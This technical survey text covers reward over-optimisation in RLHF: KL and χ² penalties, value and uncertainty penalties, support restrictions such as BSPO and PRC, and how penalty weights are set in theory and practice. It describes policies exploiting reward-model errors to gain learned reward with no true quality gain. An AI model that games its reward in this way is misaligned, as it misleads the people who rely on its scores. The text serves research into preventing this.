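Suppose every response to a prompt is truly worth 0. The reward model scores them all correctly except for one, c, which it scores at 10. The reference policy gives c once in 10,000 responses, and the penalty weight β is 1. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives c 69% of the time. Its average reward is 6.9, all from the scoring error, and its KL penalty is only 5.7.

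Checking the reward model on responses from π_ref would hardly reveal the problem, because its root-mean-square error there is only 0.1. Its average error on the trained policy's responses is 6.9.

If π_ref gives a response with probability q, that response makes up more than half of the policy's output once its lead in learned reward reaches about β·log(1/q). At β = 0.1, a lead of 1.4 points is enough for a response that π_ref gives once in a million samples.

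The problem is worse when reward errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some policies can then reach an arbitrarily high learned reward at a KL divergence close to zero, with no gain in true quality. For example, suppose a response that π_ref gives once in a million has a learned reward of 10,000. Giving it once in a thousand adds about 10 points to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006, so even β = 1,000 would subtract only about 6 points.

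If the learned reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, a KL penalty is enough to ensure that optimisation improves true quality. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scores too highly. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The extreme failure therefore looks unlikely for these models. However, Kwa and colleagues expect the independence assumption to fail in practice.

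Some recent training methods drop the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) omits it for reasoning models, which have to move far from their starting point, and replaces the learned reward with a rule that checks the final answer. Such rules can still miss part of what matters. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), training on automatically checked constraints lowered the general quality of responses. A KL coefficient of 0.05 restored the quality, but the constraint score then rose only from 22.2 to 23.0. The paper's own method reached 28.8 with no loss of quality. A KL penalty strong enough to preserve response quality can thus remove most of the benefit of training.

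### χ²-preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a divergence that grows with the probability ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½·(C(π) − 1), where C(π) = E[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] with responses drawn from π.

In the example, a policy that gives c 69% of the time would pay about 2,400 points instead of 5.7.

This divergence limits how much the reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

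average error on π's responses ≤ √C(π) · (root-mean-square error on π_ref's responses).

In the example, C(π) is about 4,730, so the bound is 68.8 × 0.1 = 6.9, which matches the actual error. The KL divergence gives no such bound without further assumptions about the errors.

The method, χPO, combines the χ² and KL penalties. A χ² penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the substitution that DPO relies on. With both penalties, the best policy under a reward r satisfies

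r(x, y) = β·φ( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that is the same for every response, where φ(z) = z + log z.

In DPO, this *link function* φ is just log z. The χPO loss is therefore the DPO loss with one function changed:

ℓ_χPO(π) = −Σ log σ( β·φ[ π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β·φ[ π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

Huang and colleagues also clip the difference inside σ to a fixed range.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). For χPO, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 10 and β = 1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. In the example, χPO's best policy gives c only 0.09% of the time.

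A KL penalty with β = 4.6 could hold c to the same level, but would also restrain improvements that the data support. Suppose π_ref splits evenly between two responses on another prompt, and one is better by 2 points. The policy trained with this KL penalty produces the better response 61% of the time, compared with 74% for χPO with β = 1.

### The guarantee and its assumption

For n comparisons and a suitable β, Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

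loss relative to a comparator π ≤ A·√(C(π)/n),

where A depends on the range of the rewards, the size of the policy class and the confidence level. Only the comparator's coverage matters. For example, a policy that always gives a response has C = 2 if π_ref gives that response half the time, and C = 100 if π_ref gives it 1% of the time. Matching the second policy equally well takes fifty times as much data. The proof does not need linear rewards or a convex model class, but A grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so the formula is of little use for deciding how much data to collect. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to private and corrupted labels.

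The guarantee assumes that π_ref produced both responses in every comparison. Barla and colleagues point out that this is often false for public data sets. The ratio π/π_ref then doesn't measure coverage, so χPO will restrict responses that are common in the data but rare under π_ref, and allow responses that are common under π_ref but missing from the data.

### A tie that a value penalty cannot break

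Huang and colleagues also prove that the single-loss value penalty, with π_ref as its calibration policy, lacks this guarantee when the model class is not convex. In their example, π_ref gives answer a with probability ½, b and c with probability 1/(2n) each, and d otherwise. Only two reward functions are available, and both score a at ½ and d at 0. The true one scores b at 1 and c at 0, and the other does the reverse.

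With n = 1,000 comparisons, about 14% of data sets contain neither b nor c. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well. They also have the same average under π_ref and the same J*(r), so a value penalty cannot favour the correct one at any α. If training selects the wrong one and β = 0.05, the KL-regularised policy gives the worthless answer c 96% of the time, whereas χPO gives c 0.5% of the time and a 99% of the time.

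If the class also contained the average of the two reward functions, the value penalty would choose it. The average scores b and c at ½ each, fits the data equally well and has a lower J*(r). A convex class always contains such averages. Neural reward models do not form a convex class, but they are far more flexible than a choice between two functions. The example therefore disproves a general guarantee but does not show that value penalties fail on language models.

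Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR summaries, averaging the final win rates over three runs:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, the usual setting for DPO, the difference is well within the standard errors. Both methods also did best in this setting, so χPO did not reach clearly higher quality. Its advantage is that it degrades much less with long training and a low β. However, the same β restrains the two methods to different degrees, and at β = 0.005 DPO is almost unrestrained. Even χPO lost more than eight points after four passes at β = 0.05.

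### BRAC and its two penalties

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) uses a framework called BRAC to compare two places where a divergence penalty can be added to a learning algorithm for control tasks. One option is called a "value penalty", but it is unrelated to fitting a reward model.

Let μ be the policy that collected the data, and D(s) the divergence between the actions of π and μ in state s. BRAC's value penalty subtracts this divergence at every step:

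V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ·( r(s_t, a_t) − β·D(s_t) ) ],

where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. In training, the estimated action value Q(s, a) moves toward the target

r(s, a) + γ·[ Q(s′, a′) − β·D(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. The policy is then updated to maximise the average of Q(s, a) − β·D(s). BRAC's *policy regularisation* uses the same policy update but leaves the divergence out of the target, which becomes

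r(s, a) + γ·Q(s′, a′).

Policy regularisation penalises divergence only in the current state. BRAC's value penalty also counts future divergence, so it lowers the estimated value of actions that lead to states where the policy would depart from the data. RLHF works the same way when engineers subtract a KL penalty from the reward at each token, because the value estimates then include the penalties on later tokens.

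Wu and colleagues tested both options on four simulated robots. For each robot, they collected five data sets of a million steps, using a partly trained policy with different kinds of added noise. The data included the true rewards, so reward-model errors played no part. These are average scores with the KL divergence:

| Robot | Partly trained policy | No divergence penalty | Policy regularisation | BRAC's value penalty |
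|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,241 | −918 | 2,233 | 2,561 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,206 | 5,883 | 6,074 | 6,169 |
| Hopper | 1,202 | 453 | 2,040 | 2,389 |
| Walker2d | 1,439 | 140 | 2,860 | 3,096 |

Using either penalty mattered far more than the choice between them. Wu and colleagues tried four divergences, and none was consistently best. The value penalty had the higher average in 15 of the 16 combinations of robot and divergence, but it was slightly more sensitive to its settings. Wu and colleagues tuned every variant on its true performance in the simulator, which would not be possible with only a fixed data set.

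Small changes in each action can also add up to a large change in the states the policy reaches. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore compares penalties on the distribution of actions with penalties on the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits. In a blood-glucose control task, for example, a state-action penalty directly limits changes in glucose levels. State-action penalties consistently worked better across five environments, and χ² divergence often beat KL divergence.

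### Support restrictions

A divergence penalty discourages the policy from giving a response much more often than the reference policy does, even if the data cover that response well. A *support restriction* only requires the policy to avoid responses that are absent from the data, so if good answers make up 1% of the data, the policy may still give them all the time. *ReFORM* (2026), which presents a method for control tasks, includes a proof that a limit on the KL divergence is stricter than a support restriction.

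A language model gives every token some probability, so a practical restriction needs a threshold. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, apply one to each token. Their method, BSPO, adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the next token in the comparison data. Let μ(a|s) be this predicted probability of token a after text s. During reinforcement learning, the target for Q(s, a) is

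r(s, a) + γ·E[ Q(s′, a′) ] if μ(a|s) > ε, and Q_min otherwise,

where Q_min is at least as low as any possible value. The policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens because they have the lowest value. Once it uses only supported tokens, their values are the same as in ordinary training. Dai and colleagues prove that the exact version of this procedure improves steadily until it reaches the best supported policy under the learned reward.

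The method assumes that reward scores are less reliable when a response contains unsupported tokens. To check this, Dai and colleagues compared responses from ordinary PPO training with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. Over three runs, the reward model agreed with a gold model on 72–76% of pairs when the responses were supported and on 58–62% when they contained an unsupported token, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported tokens are therefore a useful warning sign, but an incomplete one, because a long response can consist entirely of supported tokens and still be unlike anything in the data.

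In the main experiments, the gold model had 8 billion parameters, the policy 7 billion, and the proxies between 774 million and 2.7 billion. With every proxy, BSPO's gold score kept rising and ended higher than the scores of PPO with and without a KL penalty, two ensemble methods, and PPO with a cap on the learned reward. BSPO also avoided over-optimisation at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already begun to get worse. The published BSPO algorithm also includes an ordinary KL penalty, so the support restriction was not the only constraint on the policy.

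Dai and colleagues repeated the test with a reward model trained on the original UltraFeedback preferences and GPT-4o as the judge. These are win rates against the starting model:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

This is better evidence than the gold-score curves because the judge did not supply the training labels, although it covers only two checkpoints.

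In a separate comparison, BSPO beat RPO, the single-loss value penalty, about 70% of the time. Dai and colleagues attribute most of this gap to reinforcement learning, which lets BSPO try new responses while RPO learns only from recorded ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about which form of pessimism is better.

BSPO gave similar results with minimum values from −10 to −25, but it was more sensitive to the threshold ε. Values of ε from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ worked well, while 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ slowed improvement. Engineers still have to choose how cautious to be, but they do it by using ε to set the boundary of the data rather than by choosing a penalty weight.

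### Restricting the available actions

PRC removes unsupported actions before reinforcement learning begins. Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, define the allowed actions in state s as

{ a : μ(a|s) ≥ p }.

Continuous actions make this set hard to compute, so the practical version first trains a network to imitate the recorded actions. The policy may then choose any action within a box of radius r around the network's output. This can fail if the data contain two distinct ways of acting. For example, if half the recorded trajectories pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the network's output may point straight at the obstacle.

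The experiments used nine data sets from D4RL, a standard collection for simulated robots. Each had a million pairs of 20-step clips, labelled at random with probabilities based on the true reward. The scores below are summed over the nine data sets:

| Method | Total score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 439.0 |
| Learned reward, no penalty | 521.3 |
| Learned reward, KL penalty | 530.2 |
| Learned reward, IQL | 587.4 |
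| PRC | 669.6 |
| True reward, IQL | 730.5 |

PRC's lead is large, but several features of the test favour it or hide over-optimisation. PRC tries out actions in the simulator, while IQL learns only from recorded data. Each score is from the best policy seen during training, so a later decline would not show. PRC's policies also often scored higher on the *learned* reward than those trained with a KL penalty or no penalty, so part of the gain comes from an easier search rather than resistance to reward errors. The training curves that the paper presents as representative are better evidence of resistance. True and learned performance rose together under PRC but sometimes moved in opposite directions with a KL penalty or no penalty.

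It is unclear whether support restrictions are generally better than divergence penalties. Wu and colleagues briefly tried divergences designed to match only the support and saw no clear benefit. They suggest that their data varied more in the states visited than in the actions taken in each state, and expect the distinction to matter more in problems without a sequence of states. Researchers often treat a language model's response to a prompt as such a problem.

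### Where value and divergence penalties meet

When π_cal is the reference policy, VPO's value penalty amounts to a forward KL penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which swaps the two distributions in KL(π ‖ π_ref). *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) identifies forward KL with the imitation losses used in robotics.

By itself, the forward divergence is a poor defence against a rare, overrated response. Suppose we keep the learned reward from the first example fixed, with c at 10, but replace the usual penalty with KL(π_ref ‖ π) at weight 1. The best policy then gives c 90% of the time, up from 69%. Making c rarer under π_ref would barely help, because the forward divergence averages over π_ref's responses, which hardly ever include c.

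A value penalty avoids this because the reward changes. If no comparison includes c and the scores can adjust freely, even a small α brings c back to its reference probability of 0.01%.

A very strong divergence penalty brings the policy back to the reference policy, including any faults the reference policy has. It also may not make the reward model more certain. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), DPO policies trained with a higher β gave responses closer to the reward models' training data, but disagreement within the reward-model ensemble increased. The paper attributes this partly to less varied responses.

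| Method | What it penalises | What engineers must estimate | Effect of a very large weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value penalty | Reward models that promise a high best value | The best attainable value, or only a sample from π_cal in the single-loss form | The single-loss policy approaches π_cal, and the comparisons stop mattering |
| Uncertainty penalty | Responses whose scores are uncertain | The reward model's error at each response | The policy prefers the responses with the lowest estimated error, even if they are poor |
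| Divergence penalty | Departures from the reference policy or the data | The reference probabilities, which are known for a language model but usually estimated for control data | The policy returns to the reference policy or imitates the data |
| Support restriction | Responses or actions outside the data | Which responses or actions the data support, and a threshold | The penalty becomes a ban, and raising it further changes nothing; a stricter threshold leaves only the most common choices |

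## What theory says about the penalty weight

Nearly every penalty described so far has a weight that someone must choose. For value penalties, theorems suggest letting α grow with the square root of the number of comparisons. For uncertainty penalties, a 2026 result ties λ to the KL coefficient β. Both rules leave out or assume quantities that nobody can measure for a neural reward model, so they are a better guide to how a weight should change than to what it should be.

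### The weight as a radius

In the game form of a value penalty, an opponent picks the least favourable reward and pays ℓ(r, D)/α for its loss of fit. A single pair of responses shows what α does. Suppose raters compared a with b N times and preferred a 80% of the time. The policy always gives a, and the calibration policy always gives b, so b's score is zero. The best-fitting score for a is log 4, or 1.39. The opponent instead chooses the score s that minimises s + ℓ(s)/α. Setting the derivative to zero gives

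σ(s) = 0.8 − α/N.

The opponent thus lowers the predicted win rate of a by exactly α/N:

| Comparisons | α | Predicted win rate of a | Score of a | Drop in score, in standard errors | Rise in fitting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 79% | 1.32 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10 | 70% | 0.85 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 79.9% | 1.38 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 79% | 1.32 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 70% | 0.85 | 22 | 257 |

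A larger α lets the opponent move further from the best fit, so α acts like the radius of a confidence set. When α equals √N, the opponent lowers the score by a little over two standard errors and raises the fitting loss by about three points, whether there are 100 comparisons or 10,000. A fixed α of 10 is a reasonable margin for 100 comparisons but has almost no effect with 10,000. α also has an upper limit of 0.8N, the number of times a won. Once α reaches that limit, the opponent can lower the score indefinitely, because the fitting loss never rises faster than 0.8N per point of score.

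The pattern holds more generally. Let v be the variance of a policy's estimated value relative to the baseline. Near the best fit, lowering the estimate by t raises the fitting loss by about t²/(2v). The opponent therefore chooses t = αv, which raises the loss by about α²v/2. Since v shrinks as 1/N, this increase stays constant if α grows as √N.

In a regular model with k free parameters, the total log-likelihood of the best-fitting reward exceeds that of the true reward by about k/2 on average, however large the sample size N is. A confidence set that admits every reward within a fixed distance of the best log-likelihood can therefore keep containing the true reward as data accumulate, provided that distance is of order k/2.

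The match with a confidence set is not exact, because the radius differs between policies. A set with a fixed tolerance δ lowers a policy's value by √(2δv), in proportion to its standard error, while a value penalty lowers it by αv, in proportion to its variance. A policy with twice another's standard error therefore loses twice as much value under the confidence set and four times as much under the value penalty.

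### Where √N comes from

Cen and colleagues reach the same rule by bounding the loss from training on the penalised reward. As in the earlier decomposition, that loss is at most the amount by which a good comparator is underestimated plus the amount by which the trained policy is overestimated. Changing α raises one of these terms and lowers the other.

The penalty causes underestimation by shifting the fitted reward away from the maximum-likelihood fit. The penalty's gradient is proportional to α. The fitting loss is a sum over N comparisons, so its curvature is proportional to N. The shift is therefore proportional to α/N.

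The saddle-point argument limits overestimation to the fitted reward's advantage in fit over the true reward, divided by α. That advantage is at most a constant, apart from logarithmic factors, so this term falls as 1/α. (The printed proof has a sign the wrong way round at this step, but correcting it does not change the shape of the bound.)

Leaving out the error of the ordinary fit, which α does not affect, the bound has the form

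aα/N + b/α.

Its derivative is a/N − b/α², which is zero at

α = √(bN/a),

where the bound equals 2√(ab/N). Setting a and b to 1 gives the published choice, α = √N. This choice also satisfies Kumar and Becker's condition on the weight of their optimistic bonus.

Any constant multiple of √N gives the same rate of improvement, but the constant can matter a lot for a real data set. With N = 10,000, a = 25 and b = 4, the best α is 40 and the bound is 0.20. Using α = 100 raises the bound only to 0.29. If a is 2,500 instead, the best α is 4 and the bound is 2, while α = 100 gives 25. In general, a weight k times too large or too small multiplies the best bound by (k + 1/k)/2. An error of a factor of two raises the bound by 25%, and a factor of ten makes it about five times as large.

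Three unknown quantities determine a:

- **The range of the rewards.** The proof contains a factor of 3 + e^B, where B limits the size of the reward parameters. Raising B from 5 to 10 makes a about 145 times as large, which lowers the best α by a factor of 12.
- **Coverage of the best policy.** Measuring this requires knowing what the best policy does, which is what training is supposed to discover.
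- **Coverage of the trained policy.** This depends on how far its average features lie from those of π_cal, with more weight on directions that the comparisons cover poorly. It also depends on α, because changing α changes the policy.

The constant b reflects how much a reward model can gain by fitting noise, which depends on the number of features and the confidence level. Counting features is simple in a linear model, but a neural network has no fixed set of them.

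The guarantee's dependence on the trained policy also weakens it. If the comparisons contain no information in some direction and the trained policy moves that way, Cen and colleagues' limit on the coverage term grows as √N. With α = √N, the bound then does not shrink as data accumulate. Their theorem is therefore informative only when the data also cover the trained policy, whereas pessimism is supposed to require coverage of only one good policy.

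The theorem for the optimistic version, where raters keep judging new responses, includes some of the missing constants. The weight is √T divided by several factors, including exp(2B + B/β), where T is the number of rounds of data collection. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, that exponential factor is about 163,000, so the weight for 10,000 rounds would be at most 0.0006, compared with 100 from √T alone.

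### The weight in RPO's theorem

Liu and colleagues put more of the constants into their weight. For rewards between 0 and R, they set

η = √(24H/N) / (1 + e^R)².

Here H is the logarithm of the number of reward models needed to approximate the whole class closely, divided by the allowed probability of failure. The equivalent weight for a summed loss is α = ηN, which again grows as √N.

The derivation follows the same pattern as the one for VPO. Let Δ be the root-mean-square amount by which the opponent changes the predicted reward differences on the data. If the comparator's coverage coefficient is C, a change of Δ can lower its relative value by at most CΔ. The loss of fit costs the opponent at least 2Δ²/(η(1 + e^R)⁴). The largest possible net reduction is

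C²(1 + e^R)⁴η/8.

This term grows with η. The trained policy's overestimation adds 3H/(ηN), which falls with η. Minimising the sum gives

η = √(24H/N) / (C(1 + e^R)²),

which is the published weight divided by C. Liu and colleagues leave C out because nobody knows it in advance, and the bound is larger as a result. If C is 10, these two terms add up to about five times their minimum.

The reward range matters far more. With N = 10,000 and H = 100, a range of 1 gives η = 0.035, or α = 354. A range of 5, at which the best response beats the worst 99.3% of the time, gives η = 0.00002, or α = 0.22. VPO's simple choice of α = 100 lies between these values. The weight falls this sharply because the theory allows for a worst case in which every comparison is between very unequal responses. Real comparisons are usually closer, so the theoretical weight is too small when the reward range is wide.

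The theorems also differ in how β is set. Cen and colleagues measure success by reward minus the KL penalty and keep β fixed. Liu and colleagues measure success by reward alone, so the KL penalty adds error, which they shrink by setting β = 1/√N. As a result, when data accumulate, the coefficient on the imitation loss (αβ for a summed loss) grows as √N under the VPO rule but stays constant under the RPO rule.

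### Sums, averages and units

The rule α = √N assumes that the fitting loss is a sum over comparisons, as in VPO. Training software usually averages the loss instead. Dividing the whole objective by N leaves its minimum unchanged but turns the penalty weight into α/N:

ℓ(r, D)/N + (α/N)·J*(r).

The rule for an averaged loss is therefore 1/√N. With 10,000 comparisons, the same penalty has a weight of 100 if the code sums the loss and 0.01 if it averages the loss. Using 100 with an averaged loss makes the penalty 10,000 times too strong, which in the example with a and b is far beyond the point where the opponent can lower the score without limit. Using 0.01 with a summed loss makes the penalty 10,000 times too weak, which effectively turns it off.

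As the amount of data grows, the penalty weight should increase if the loss is summed over the data and decrease if it is averaged. In both cases, the penalty becomes weaker relative to the evidence.

If the code sums the loss over a batch of 128 comparisons and adds the average value term once per batch, the matching weight is 128/√N, or 1.28 for 10,000 comparisons. Going through the data several times does not change N. Comparisons that share a source count for less than their full number, because the theorems assume independent comparisons. VPO's ARC-Challenge experiment, for example, drew three comparisons from each question. For all 3,357 of its comparisons, the rule gives a weight of 58 for a summed loss and 0.017 for an averaged one. The experiment used a weight of 1, which matches neither.

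The right penalty weight also depends on the units of the reward. The standard Bradley-Terry loss fixes these units, with one point of reward equal to one unit of log-odds. Some code divides the scores by a constant c, then multiplies their differences by c inside the loss. The predictions are the same, but the value is c times smaller, so α must be c times larger to have the same effect, and β must be c times smaller to produce the same policies.

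Even with the units fixed, β changes what the penalty acts on. Take the earlier example of a response that π_ref gives once in 10,000 times and that the reward model scores at 10, while everything else scores 0. With π_ref as the calibration policy, these are the values and the pressure on that response's score:

| β | J*(r), relative to the baseline | Downward pressure on the score, per unit of α |
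|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.08 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |

At β = 10, the best policy rarely gives the overrated response, so the penalty has little effect on that response's score. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives it almost every time, and the penalty applies to its score at full weight. An α that worked at one β may therefore work poorly at another.

In the single-loss form, β also multiplies the weight α, so cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 with α fixed makes the coefficient on the imitation loss ten times smaller. If the code instead treats αβ as a single setting and holds it fixed, the same cut makes α ten times larger. Comparing penalty weights between papers requires knowing N, β, whether the loss is a sum or an average, and whether the coefficient already includes β.

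### A formula for uncertainty penalties

Hahami and colleagues derive a weight for uncertainty penalties from a similar game, played separately for each response. Instead of one score, the reward model gives a distribution p over possible rewards. An opponent replaces p with a worse distribution Q and pays β times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is

r_low = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p) }.

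The solution mirrors the one for the best policy under a KL penalty. Let Q* be proportional to p(r)·exp(−r/β), which shifts probability toward low rewards. The expression in braces then equals

β·KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ].

The first term is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*, so

r_low = −β log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ].

If p is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, the expectation inside the logarithm is exp(−μ/β + s²/(2β²)). This gives

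r_low = μ − s²/(2β).

That is the variance penalty used with ensembles, with λ = 1/(2β).

Suppose one response has a mean reward of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. At β = 0.5, λ is 1 and the effective rewards are 2.00 and 1.96, so the more uncertain response is barely ahead. At β = 0.1, λ is 5 and the effective rewards are −2.0 and 1.8, which reverses their order. It makes sense for the uncertainty penalty to be stronger when the KL penalty is weak, because the policy can then exploit errors more freely.

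For VPO, the quadratic approximation gives a similar result. Once the opponent's loss of fit is included, the policy's value falls by αv/2, so α corresponds to 1/β in the formula of Hahami and colleagues. But the two rules for setting the weight have different effects as data accumulate. With α = √N, the value penalty keeps subtracting about the same number of standard errors. With λ = 1/(2β), the uncertainty penalty subtracts s/(2β) standard deviations, so it subtracts fewer as s shrinks. At β = 0.1, it subtracts five standard deviations when s = 1 but only half of one when s = 0.1, which is too little to make the lowered reward a reliable lower bound on the true reward.

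The variance formula is exact only for a normal distribution. For five ensemble scores of 1.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2 and 3.2, the exact effective reward at β = 1 is 2.38 and the variance formula gives 2.40. At β = 0.1, the exact value is 1.36, but the variance formula gives −1.2, far below any score in the ensemble. The exact value never falls below the lowest score. It approaches the mean at high β and the minimum at low β, so the exact formula links the three ensemble rules that Coste and colleagues compared.

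### Why λ = 1/(2β) is not a finished answer

In the formula, β limits both how far the policy can move from π_ref and how far the opponent can move from the predicted reward distribution. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients need not be equal, but set them equal for simplicity. If the opponent's coefficient is cβ instead, then λ = 1/(2cβ), and c still has to be chosen, though it is easier to interpret than λ.

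Even the sign of the penalty depends on an assumption. In the same paper, a Bayesian calculation that averages over the possible rewards, with no opponent, gives μ + s²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the effective reward. The penalty comes from choosing to guard against the worst case, much as the sign of VPO's value term depends on whether new data will arrive.

The formula also assumes that the ensemble variance s² is accurate. Mistakes that the ensemble members share make s² too small. If the ensemble overstates the variance by a factor of four, the right weight is a quarter of 1/(2β). A tuned λ can correct such errors, and Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning may have been doing so in earlier experiments. Setting λ by formula removes that correction. They note that ordinary comparison labels make an accurate variance harder to obtain, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference can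 lead to the same recorded choice. They recommend recording how confident raters are and training on that with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities.

Small ensembles give noisy variance estimates. For normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from K members is √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71% for five members. In the example with s = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula should subtract 5 points, but if the variance estimate is off by one standard error, it subtracts about 1.5 or 8.5. Ten members reduce the relative standard error to 47%, and reaching 10% would take 201. These errors matter most at low β, where λ is large and multiplies them.

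### Neural networks and the missing constants

None of these theorems gives a weight that an engineer could compute for a neural reward model. The VPO result assumes linear rewards. The RPO result does not, but its H grows with the size of the class. As a rough guide, H is at least of the order of the number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 60,000 comparisons, √(H/N) is then about 340, before multiplying by the reward range and coverage. This makes the bound useless, since no policy can lose more than the full range of the reward. Neural networks often generalise much better than their parameter counts would imply, but the theorem does not show by how much.

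The penalty weight that minimises a bound on the loss can also differ from the one that minimises the actual loss. Buckman and colleagues state that a partial uncertainty penalty is generally best, but their own bound is lowest when the learner subtracts the full margin, because the worst-covered policy is always at least as uncertain as the comparator. A smaller penalty can still work better in practice, because the margin allows for unusually large errors and most are smaller. The same caution applies to √N, because it balances two worst cases.

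Cen and colleagues leave adaptive rules, which would set α without prior knowledge of these quantities, to future work. A later result suggests that a value penalty may not always be necessary. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) studies games in which two players choose responses and each is subject to a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Its method fits the payoffs by least squares and solves the resulting game without pessimism. With n recorded plays, the method's error shrinks as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for earlier pessimistic methods.

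The reason is easiest to see with a single policy. Suppose the fitted reward is within ε of the true reward for every response. Training on it lowers the true KL-penalised objective by exactly β times the KL divergence between the trained policy and the best one. That divergence is at most (ε/β)²/2, so the loss is at most ε²/(2β). With ε = 0.1 and β = 1, the loss is at most 0.005. Quadrupling the data typically halves ε, which cuts this bound to a quarter.

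The result applies to KL-regularised performance in games with noisy numerical payoffs, so it does not directly replace the theorems for VPO and RPO. It also requires the recorded plays to cover every way one player could deviate while the other plays the equilibrium strategy. When β is low, the limit ε²/(2β) becomes large unless the reward errors are very small.

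## Choosing the penalty weight on preliminary runs

Theory does not determine the constant in the penalty weight, so researchers find it by trial. They train policies at several weights, compare the results and use the best weight for the runs they report. Papers seldom describe this step in more than a few sentences, although it can determine whether a penalty appears to work.

### The usual procedure

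1. Choose a grid of candidate weights. Each is usually a fixed multiple of the one before, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, because even the right order of magnitude is unknown. Zero belongs on the grid too, since it turns the penalty off.
2. Train a policy at each weight with all other settings the same. These preliminary runs are often shorter than the final ones, or use a smaller model or part of the data.
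3. Score each policy on something other than the reward it was trained on.
4. Fix the weight with the best score. If it lies at the edge of the grid, extend the grid, because a better value may lie beyond.
5. Train again at that weight with new random seeds, and report results on data that played no part in the choice.

A grid with tenfold steps has a value within a factor of 3.2 of the best penalty weight, provided the best weight is inside the grid's range. In the simple trade-off between underestimation and overestimation, an error of that size raises the bound on the loss by up to 74%. Halving the steps on the logarithmic scale cuts this to 17%, but covering the range from 0.01 to 10 then takes seven runs instead of four. The best penalty weight also depends on the KL coefficient β, so β has to be varied too, and trying four values of each takes sixteen runs.

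Cen and colleagues followed this procedure for VPO on the ARC-Challenge science questions. They tried values of α from 0.01 to 10 and used α = 1 for the reported results on all three language models. For the comparison methods, they set DPO's β to 0.1 and IPO's corresponding coefficient to 1.0 based on "preliminary experiments". They also state in the main text that they tuned every method on the validation set.

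The paper does not list the values tried between 0.01 and 10 or the score at each one. It also does not specify whether the code summed or averaged the fitting loss, so α = 1 cannot be compared directly with the √N rule. The range tried includes the rule's value for an averaged loss but not its value for a summed loss, which is 58. If the code summed the loss, as the paper's equations do, the search never reached the weight that the paper's theorem recommends.

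Searches like this can be quick. Training the 13-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps took about two hours on 128 TPU v4 processors, so trying four weights at full length would take about eight.

### Grids and chosen weights

These are the searches behind some of the experiments described earlier:

| Method | Weight | Values tried | Value used | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPO on a fixed data set | α | Between 0.01 and 10 | 1 | Performance on the validation set |
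| VPO with new judgements during training | Starting α | Several | 0.01 and 0.1, both reported | Not stated |
| RPO | η | Not listed | 0.005 for both models | Held-out part of the preference data |
| Ensemble, mean minus λ × variance | λ | Several, shown in a plot | 0.5 | Gold reward |
| PURM | λ | 0, 10 and 50 | 10 | Win rate against GPT-4o's responses, judged by GPT-4o-mini |

PURM's grid is the coarsest, with only three values. Sun and colleagues found that λ = 0 behaved much like an ordinary reward model and that λ = 50 kept the policy from learning a stable strategy. PURM's uncertainty estimate is an average overlap between 0 and 1, so the penalty can subtract at most λ from the reward. At λ = 50, a response with an estimate 0.1 higher than another's loses five more points of reward, enough to outweigh a difference in quality that raters would recognise about 99% of the time. The results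 show that some penalty helps and that too much is harmful, but the best λ could be 3 or 30.

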